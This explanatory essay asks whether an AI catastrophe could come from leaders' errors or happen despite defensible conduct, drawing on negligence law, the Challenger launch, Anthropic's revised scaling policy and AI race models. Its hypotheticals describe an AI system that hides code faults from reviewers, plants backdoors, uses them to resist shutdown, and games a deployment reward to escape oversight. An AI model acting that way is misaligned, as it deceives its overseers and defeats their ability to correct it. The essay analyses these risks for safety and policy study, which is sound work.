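# Catastrophe by leaders' error and catastrophe despite defensible conduct in AI development

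## Where the question comes from

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence severely harms humanity as a whole, up to and including extinction. Most writing on the subject concerns what an AI system might do, but the leaders whose decisions set the course of AI development, chiefly the heads of AI companies and governments, also matter. They might cause a catastrophe through serious mistakes, or one might happen even though each of them acted in a way that careful people could defend. Two hypothetical versions of the same disaster show the difference.

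A company has built an AI system that writes and maintains software for hospitals, banks and electricity grids. Six weeks before the release, the head of testing reports that the system hides faults in its code from the engineers who review it. She asks for a delay to find out why. The chief executive reads her report, thinks she is overcautious and releases the system on schedule. Over the next year, the system plants backdoors in the software it maintains. When engineers notice and try to shut it down, it uses the backdoors to stay in control. Electricity grids fail in several countries, and a great many people die.

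In a second case, the system and the deaths are the same, but the people are different. The engineers run every test they know of, and the system passes. Two outside teams repeat the tests and find no faults. The chief executive asks whether to wait anyway. Her advisers answer that a rival with weaker safety work is a month behind, and that nobody can name a further check that waiting would allow. The regulator agrees. The company releases the product first to customers who could manage without it, then slowly to others. But the system has faults that appear only under conditions no tester had thought to create, and a year later the same grids fail.

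An inquiry into the disregarded report would find an error, meaning a decision that a careful person with the same information and authority would not have made. In the case where the tests showed no problems and the company still considered whether to wait, an inquiry would find only defensible conduct, and the disaster would be a no-fault catastrophe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that real organisations could come close to catastrophe without blameworthy conduct. In its account, a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, "not through negligence or malice" but through ordinary organisational dynamics. The paper bases this on a comparison with three earlier technological disasters rather than on observation inside AI companies, and a strict reviewer might count part of the drift as error.

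### Developers, misalignment and the race

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, notes that the heads of all three had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI has no agreed definition. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, concerns systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and says developers could plausibly have such systems by 2030.

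Developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts a vast number of internal parameters until the system's outputs score well on examples and rewards the developers have chosen. The resulting system may pursue aims its developers did not intend, which is called misalignment, and nobody can yet determine a system's aims from its parameters with much confidence.

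Shah and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a system to write code and rewards it for how many of its changes are deployed. The developer hopes the system will learn to write good code, but it learns to get its changes deployed instead. The two aims produce much the same behaviour under close human review, so the developer comes to trust the system and gives it more permissions and less oversight. The system then inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no oversight.

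They describe two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, the reward is flawed, as it is here. In goal misgeneralization, the reward matches what the developers want on the training examples, but it matches another aim equally well, and the system learns that aim instead. They call specification gaming very common. They are much less sure that training will produce systems with harmful long-range goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. When they wrote, they had not seen misgeneralization produce such goals.

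More testing would catch some of this, but testing takes time and developers compete on speed. An early release can bring customers, investment and staff, and governments see military and economic advantage in having the leading companies on their own soil. The result can be a race in which each developer gains by moving faster and loses by spending time on safety. Companies are racing each other, and so are states, above all the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, called for the two governments to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group acknowledged that its audience would probably not listen.

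A front-runner's lead time is how long it could slow down before a rival caught up, and this limits how cautious it can be without losing the lead. In *AI 2027*, a single company dominates the American race, and in one of the endings it learns that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives the same fictional company two rivals only one month behind. It could then spend about a month on a suspicious test result before it lost the lead. The one-month gap is a fictional assumption, but AI Futures Project chose a tighter field because it saw several companies competing for first place at the start of 2026.

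### Accidents, misuse and structure

For some years, researchers sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", which can happen when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse meant using AI for unethical ends, such as political deepfakes or drones that carry explosives. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described this division as the prevailing approach and argued that it leaves out a great deal.

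Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accidents both direct attention to the last step before the harm and to a single agent. People who think about misuse look for ways to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those who think about accidents look for a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed instead that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They called this third perspective structural, using the social scientists' term for the environment and incentives in which people act.

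The essay's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the essay acknowledges, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

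AI could affect structure in a similar way. If AI-assisted surveillance let one nuclear power track another's hidden submarines and missiles, the exposed country would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. A war could follow in which no AI system took part. Structure also affects AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. On Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

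This is a convincing argument for looking at incentives but a poor example of blamelessness, since most people would say that the engineers should have left the brake on. The pressure explains their choice but does not make it defensible. The essay did not claim that they were blameless. It was meant to widen the search for remedies beyond better engineers and stricter punishment, to norms and institutions that shift everyone's behaviour together.

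Later writers disagreed about what "structural" refers to. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study of European law, lists structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks as a type for organisations to manage. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective on any risk. On this view, the Uber crash is partly an accident and partly a product of incentives, so it makes no sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural. This is a reasonable objection to treating structural risk as a separate type, because comparing it with leaders' errors would count some disasters twice. The term works as a category only if it is limited to risk that comes from how actors' incentives and choices interact, and that no single actor could remove by behaving differently.

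Specialists also disagree about how much blame these words imply, so the labels are no guide to who was at fault. Krueger (2023) complained in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests villains who wanted the harm. He expected reckless and negligent deployment, which fits neither word, and thought most of the extinction risk was structural. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that he heard the words the other way round, because people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

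### Google DeepMind's four areas

Two years later, Google DeepMind published its safety plan, with Shah as first author and Dafoe among his co-authors. They divided harms into four areas, grouping those with similar remedies, and they warn that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

| Area | What happens | Example from Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
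| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be false |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | A system running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm grows out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems | AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control |

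Structural risks are harms "arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems" that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing one system's alignment or safety controls. Shah and colleagues add that no human or AI intends these harms, and that the cause works slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. They exclude structural risks from their plan, arguing that a single developer can do little about problems that call for new norms or institutions.

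"Mistakes" is the category name most likely to mislead a newcomer, because it refers to the AI system's own mistakes. In a present-day example, a system takes a joke for advice and recommends glue to keep cheese on a pizza. If a chief executive dismisses a test report and the system then knowingly causes harm, that harm counts as misalignment, even though the executive made a mistake in the everyday sense. It would also count as misalignment if the executive had done everything right. The older division classes both disasters as accidents.

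Shah and colleagues write that standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because severe harm is a high bar. The practices they mean, such as testing, are good at catching slips by designers and operators. It is less clear that these practices restrain someone with the authority to cut testing short.

Their definition of structural risks doesn't pick out the blameless cases either, although a figure in the same document describes the area as harm for which "no single agent is at fault". The definition depends on whether one party could have prevented the harm, which is a separate matter from whether that party is to blame. Suppose ten companies all skip the same safety test, and any one of them would cause the disaster even if the other nine reformed. Changing one company's behaviour would not prevent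 the harm, so the definition fits, yet all ten are at fault. Conversely, a single engineer might make a reasonable choice that turns out to be fatal, when a different choice would have saved everybody. The definition doesn't fit that case, although the engineer is not at fault.

### Schemes that come closer to fault

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists at Berkeley, tried to sort risks by accountability. Their decision tree divides risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. The first branch is diffusion of responsibility, where nobody in particular is accountable. In the story they use to illustrate it, companies hand their management over to software because those that refuse cannot compete on price. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another and no longer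 need to serve people. The next branches cover technology whose effects are bigger or worse than its creators expected. The last ones cover "willful indifference", in which creators knowingly allow widespread harm for profit or influence, and then weapons used by criminals and by states.

Willful indifference is misconduct, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule or imposes a risk they know to be unacceptable. An honest error is harder to classify. The tree branches on what the creators actually expected, and careless people often expect no harm because they never checked for it. The executive who dismissed the test report and the one who had no report to dismiss would both fall on the "worse than expected" branch.

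*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a category of accidents that covers both human and AI decisions, and limits it to cases where developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. This is nearly a definition of catastrophe despite defensible conduct. But one of its historical examples is the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which Shah and colleagues cite as a case of upper management not taking their subordinates' concerns seriously enough.

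No one can count the two kinds from existing records either, although categories and cases are plentiful. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) mentions at least 74 frameworks for AI risk and a repository of more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents in the news, tags each incident by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. An executive's approval would be tagged as human, unintentional and pre-deployment whether it was careless or careful.

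Lawyers use finer categories. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* thought they were a good way to sort cases, and listed them as intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence, and accident, where nobody could have expected the person to foresee the harm. The line between negligence and accident separates the two chief executives.

Catastrophe in AI development could come through leaders' errors or despite defensible conduct. Whether this distinction matters for reducing the danger depends on two questions. Which kind is more dangerous? And should effort go into improving leaders' decisions, or into addressing the races and gaps in knowledge that could lead to catastrophe even when leaders decide carefully?

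## What counts as an error and what counts as defensible conduct

The executive who dismissed the test report is an easy case because the warning was in writing and the executive had read it. Most decisions are less well documented, and people usually judge them after learning the outcome. The definitions have to work for those decisions too.

An action or omission is an error if no careful person with the same information and authority would have chosen it. That information includes whatever a careful person would have found out. Otherwise a chief executive could avoid every error by commissioning no tests. An engineer with no power to delay a release does not err by failing to delay it, though she may err by keeping quiet about what she found. If some careful people would have released the system and others would have waited, neither choice is an error.

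Conduct counts as misconduct only if someone knows they are breaking a rule or taking an unacceptable risk. If the executive had believed the report and released the system anyway to collect a bonus, that would have been misconduct. Instead, the executive made an error by assuming, without checking, that the head of testing was overcautious.

Conduct is defensible if a careful person in the same position could have justified it at the time, whatever the outcome. A company that skips its tests and happens to release a harmless system has still made an error.

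### Setting the outcome aside

People are bad at judging a decision by what was knowable at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short accounts of obscure events, one of them a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways each event could have ended. He told some readers nothing about the ending. He told the others that one of the four had happened, but he gave different groups different endings, so most of them believed something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

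Readers who knew no ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent among readers who thought the British had won. That belief also changed which details in the account they considered important. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and in a third he asked them to guess the answers of people who did not know it. Both groups overestimated how much anyone could have foreseen. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Fischhoff's subjects were largely unaware that they had it.

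Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in legal judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other people learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them called the city negligent. Telling people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

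An inquiry into an AI catastrophe would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, and would probably find too many errors. The best protection against this is evidence from before the outcome, such as test reports, written objections and forecasts. Good outcomes can also distort judgment, because a company that has released five risky systems without harm will find it easy to believe that the risks were always small.

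### Careful by whose standard?

One could judge leaders against their own interest, what other companies do, or what a reasonable person would do. The same decision can be sound by one standard and an error by another.

A company acting purely in its own interest still has some reason to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain that in most industries customers pay less for dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators step in. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can hardly tell how safe a complex system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They illustrate this kind of harm with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners.

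Because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, it can have much less to lose from a catastrophe than the world does. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a system that has one chance in 1,000 of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million. A $2 billion precaution that removes the danger is therefore well worth its cost to the world, but not to the shareholders. An executive who refuses it may have served the shareholders faithfully and still have made an error. Askell and colleagues do not believe that companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating them as if they did can become self-fulfilling.

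Following industry custom can still be an error, even though custom looks more demanding because it reflects what many experienced people have found practical. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two barges sank. Other tugs had heard the storm forecast by radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Supplying radios was not the custom, and only one tug line did so. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He reasoned that a reliable set cost little and that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt it. Some precautions, he wrote, were so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

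Industry custom is better treated as evidence of whether an AI company erred than as the standard for judging it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with a published framework for catastrophic risks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so if custom were the standard, they could all weaken their safeguards together and none of them would have erred. A company that omits a test every rival runs still needs a good explanation, but running the usual tests doesn't show that they are enough.

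English and American courts have used the reasonable person as a measure of negligence since the nineteenth century. In an English case of 1837, a farmer called Menlove stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, but the court refused to let the standard of care vary with each person's judgment. Under the same standard, an AI executive's sincere confidence in a system would not be a defence.

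Hand later turned reasonable care into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been minding it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner must take the precaution when

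B < P × L

The probability that counts is the amount by which a precaution would reduce the chance of harm. Suppose an AI company can postpone a release for a month to run one more test, at a cost of $50 million. Its engineers think there is one chance in 1,000 that the system has a fault that would do $100 billion of damage, and that the test would find it. The expected damage (P × L) is $100 million, twice the cost of waiting, so skipping the test would be an error. If the test had only a one in four chance of finding the fault, waiting would prevent just $25 million of expected damage, and releasing the system without the test would be defensible.

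The formula becomes very strict when the loss is human extinction. At $10 million a life, which is near the values American regulators use, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion. A precaution costing $1 billion would be worth taking if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 80 million. No one can estimate the effect of a safety test that finely. Hand admitted in a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that the quantities can seldom really be measured. For catastrophes, the formula mainly helps to show what people disagree about. Two careful people may agree about the cost of waiting and the size of the loss but reach opposite conclusions because their estimates of P differ by a factor of 1,000.

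Askell and colleagues call a system responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks of harm, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. For irreversible catastrophes, they say, this generally means the risk must be very low. A developer who has hardly tested a system cannot meet this standard just by estimating a low risk. The definition also moves the judgment from the industry to the public, who bear most of the risk.

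The definition of responsible development describes the system, but a leader has to choose among the options available. Every option might carry a risk that most people would reject, even stopping, if a less careful rival would then take over. No choice would then count as responsible development, yet one of them might still be the best that a careful person could do. Failing to meet the definition is therefore strong evidence of error, but not proof.

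### Whether "accident" excuses or blames

Krueger and Shah disagreed over whether the word "accident" excuses developers or blames them, but each conceded something in the discussion under Krueger's post. Shah agreed that "accident" suggests blamelessness when nobody is deploying a product. Krueger called Shah's reply a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical argument against his own preferred word, "structural". He still worried that talk of blame leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

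Readers understood the word "accident" in almost opposite ways. John Wentworth associated it with painfully obvious risks that nobody had reduced, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He asked whether Krueger would object if everyone replaced "accident" with a phrase meaning only that the people who ran the system had not wanted the result. Krueger said he would, because in his experience people start with that broad sense and then reason as if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

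Krueger was right that moving from "unintended" to "unforeseeable" is harmful, and Shah was right that the word alone doesn't cause it. Seb Farquhar identified the missing category of events that nobody intends but that negligence causes. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to humanity for a large personal benefit. Doing so is misconduct if they know the risk is unacceptable, and an error if they have persuaded themselves that it is small when a careful person would not have been persuaded.

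Rob Bensinger raised a practical objection to naming the danger after a state of mind. A researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice no reckless feelings and conclude that the warning is meant for someone else. The court in Menlove's case had already avoided this problem by comparing his conduct with a prudent man's, regardless of how he felt about it.

### The replacement test

A leader can make an error without causing the catastrophe that follows. The replacement test is whether the catastrophe would still have happened if careful people had held the leaders' posts. Lawyers use a similar test for causes, asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act.

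In the case of the disregarded report, a careful executive would have granted the delay. If engineers would then have discovered why the system hid faults, the executive's error caused the catastrophe. But if no existing test could have revealed the hidden mechanism, a careful executive would have waited two months, found nothing, consulted outsiders and released the system, and the same grids would have failed. The real executive still made an error, so this is not a no-fault catastrophe, but better leadership would not have prevented it. Anyone trying to reduce the risk needs to know that as much as who was at fault.

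We should imagine careful people in place of all the leaders at once. If ten companies all skip the same safety test, replacing one chief executive would change nothing, but replacing all ten would prevent the disaster. The replacements must have the real leaders' powers and information, plus whatever a careful person would have found out. The answer will usually be a probability. For example, a careful executive might have cut the chance of disaster from one in ten to one in thirty, which is well worth having even though it doesn't guarantee that anyone is saved.

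### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The air temperature at lift-off was 36 degrees.

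The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that "the decision to launch the Challenger was flawed". It found that the senior officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The commission also examined what the people on the call could have worked out. They had looked only at the flights on which the rings were damaged, and found no clear link with temperature. If they had included the flights without damage, they would have seen that the rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65 degrees, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. In judging whether they made an error, this counts as something they knew, because the records existed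 and the comparison would have taken about an hour.

After years of work on the records and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. When damage to the O-rings first appeared, engineers analysed it, judged it to be within a safety margin and recorded that judgment through the proper reviews. Each acceptance made the next one easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat as normal what it once treated as a warning. On the evening before the launch, the managers applied their usual demand for numerical evidence, but the engineers' case rested partly on impressions they could not put into numbers.

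Vaughan's evidence is a good reason to acquit most of the managers of misconduct, but it does not show that they made no error. NASA's procedures were a custom, like the tugs' lack of radios, and people can follow a custom carefully and still take less care than the danger requires. The engineers who knew the joint best had given the managers a specific warning. The managers treated the lack of proof that the joint would fail as permission to launch, and a careful person could have recognised that evening that this was a mistake.

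Hand's formula shows that the mistake lay in how NASA's managers estimated the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, reported that the managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. A replacement shuttle later cost about $1.7 billion. Leaving out the value of the lives, a delay that removed the whole risk would have been worth $17,000 on the managers' figure and $17 million on the engineers'. If a short delay would have done so at a cost of $5 million, the managers' choice was consistent with their estimate, but the estimate was indefensible because a programme with two dozen flights behind it had far too little evidence for one in 100,000.

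The replacement test gives different results for different posts. Careful people in the top posts would probably have launched, because the engineers' objection did not reach them that night. A careful manager on the call would probably have waited for warmer weather. That would probably have saved this crew, although the joint would still have been defective and might have killed another. Hindsight makes the engineers' warning seem stronger than it was, but they gave it in writing before the launch and identified the part that failed.

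### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company means to handle catastrophic risks. For more than two years it included a pledge, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described as "a public commitment". Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. The company set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and required stronger safeguards for each.

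Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge. The company now lists the measures it will take whatever others do, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone. Its main stated reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

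The accompanying announcement by Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The company had expected its thresholds to give clear warnings, but they had not. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards that the old policy might have required were beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". An executive told *TIME*, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

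The new policy still provides for delay in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to hold that model back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all those near the frontier can make such an argument. Neither promise would apply if several companies were close together and one of them was careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

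Critics mostly attacked the broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking it made future agreements harder, both among companies and with governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also reproduced an older exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later said in his defence that he had stated what the conditions were but had never said they would not change.

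The pledge did allow exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through its first two versions. The first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. The rewrite changed the default from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others fell short to weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

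Three decisions need separate verdicts. The first is the original promise, and the way Anthropic let people understand it is hard to defend. A careful company in 2023 could have foreseen that rivals might not follow, and the exit clause suggests that Anthropic did. Letting employees describe a conditional plan as binding was at least an error. It would be misconduct only if the leaders knew that people were relying on a false impression and chose not to correct it. Mowshowitz comes close to alleging this, but outsiders' memories of conversations cannot establish what the leaders knew.

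Removing the pledge is easier to defend, and even the critics partly defended it. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought it right to abandon it, but also believed the company should stop building more powerful systems and campaign for a general pause. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but changed their minds. They thought an open change was better than a promise the company would not keep, partly because the old policy rewarded the company for denying that its models had crossed a threshold. A decision is probably not an error if people who distrust it would have made much the same one.

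The company's reasoning still has a gap, because pausing can lower the total risk even if a careless rival continues. Suppose the company's next system carries a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and the rival's carries three in 1,000. If the rival will release its system either way, the total is about four in 1,000 without a pause and three in 1,000 with one. The argument for continuing works only if a careful leading company makes the rival's system safer or keeps it off the market, for instance by producing safety research that the rival uses or by persuading governments to regulate. Anthropic asserts something like this, and it may be true, but Anthropic profits from believing this forecast. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause could itself have alarmed governments into acting.

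They also name some precautions that the company left out even though the burden would have been small. It could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Even if competition made it too burdensome to promise a pause, these precautions were still manageable. On Hand's reasoning, these omissions are harder to justify than the removal that drew the headlines.

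Anthropic may face the remaining decision in the future. Under Version 3.0, it could judge that the whole industry's systems pose a high risk and still release its own system because that system adds comparatively little to the risk. Knowingly imposing an unacceptable risk is misconduct. But if the danger would be just as great without the release, a careful person might be able to justify it, and every developer in the race could make the same argument. The policy requires Anthropic to explain such a decision in a published report that includes an analysis of its competitors. The board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

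## How competition can cause catastrophe among careful developers

If every developer in a race justifies its releases by pointing to careless rivals, the danger can grow even though a careful person might accept each developer's argument. Economists call it a market failure when people compete in ways that make sense for each of them but leave everyone worse off than another arrangement would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes market failures as one of the obstacles to managing AI risk.

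### A race between two teams

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

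Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the more careful it is, the more easily the follower can overtake it by being less careful. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect from winning. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

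s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The highest safety level that meets this condition is the leader's lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader chooses this level because more care would let the follower overtake it, while less would add risk for no benefit.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.05, which would give it an expected value lower than the 0.05 it gets from letting the leader win. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the leader could win with full precautions, its expected value would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2. But this requires a promise from the follower that the leader can rely on, because the follower could otherwise set its safety just under 0.8 and win.

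Neither team errs by its own values, but a careful person might not share those values. A team with an enmity of 0.8 would rather accept a 79 per cent chance of disaster than see its rival succeed safely. That is defensible only if it has good reason to think the rival's use of AI would be almost as destructive as a disaster. If people with an enmity of 0.2 ran both teams, the leading team could choose complete safety and the danger would disappear. On the replacement test, better leaders would have prevented this catastrophe.

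Disaster in a very close race is harder to blame on the leaders' values. With a lead of 0.02, even an enmity of 0.1 reduces the leading team's safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster even though each team values a rival's safe success at nine tenths of its own. The leading team could end the race by dropping out, since the follower would then have nobody to race against. The model doesn't include that choice, but a team with an enmity of 0.1 would take it, because a rival's safe success is worth 0.9 to it and its own gamble only 0.2. In a race among ten teams, dropping out would achieve much less, because the next team would take the leader's place.

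### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when nobody knows in advance who will be ahead. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum (μ). A high maximum means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. When enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

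| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because each has less to lose by lowering its safety. Suppose a team that knows nothing lowers its safety, s, by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk in races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). As n grows, each team is less likely to have won anyway, so it chooses a lower level of safety.

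In the paper's model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows nothing chooses for the average case, whereas one that discovers it is barely ahead has to cut its safety sharply to stay there. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

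Later work supports the result on the number of teams. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The result on information depends on assuming that each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what its rivals do.

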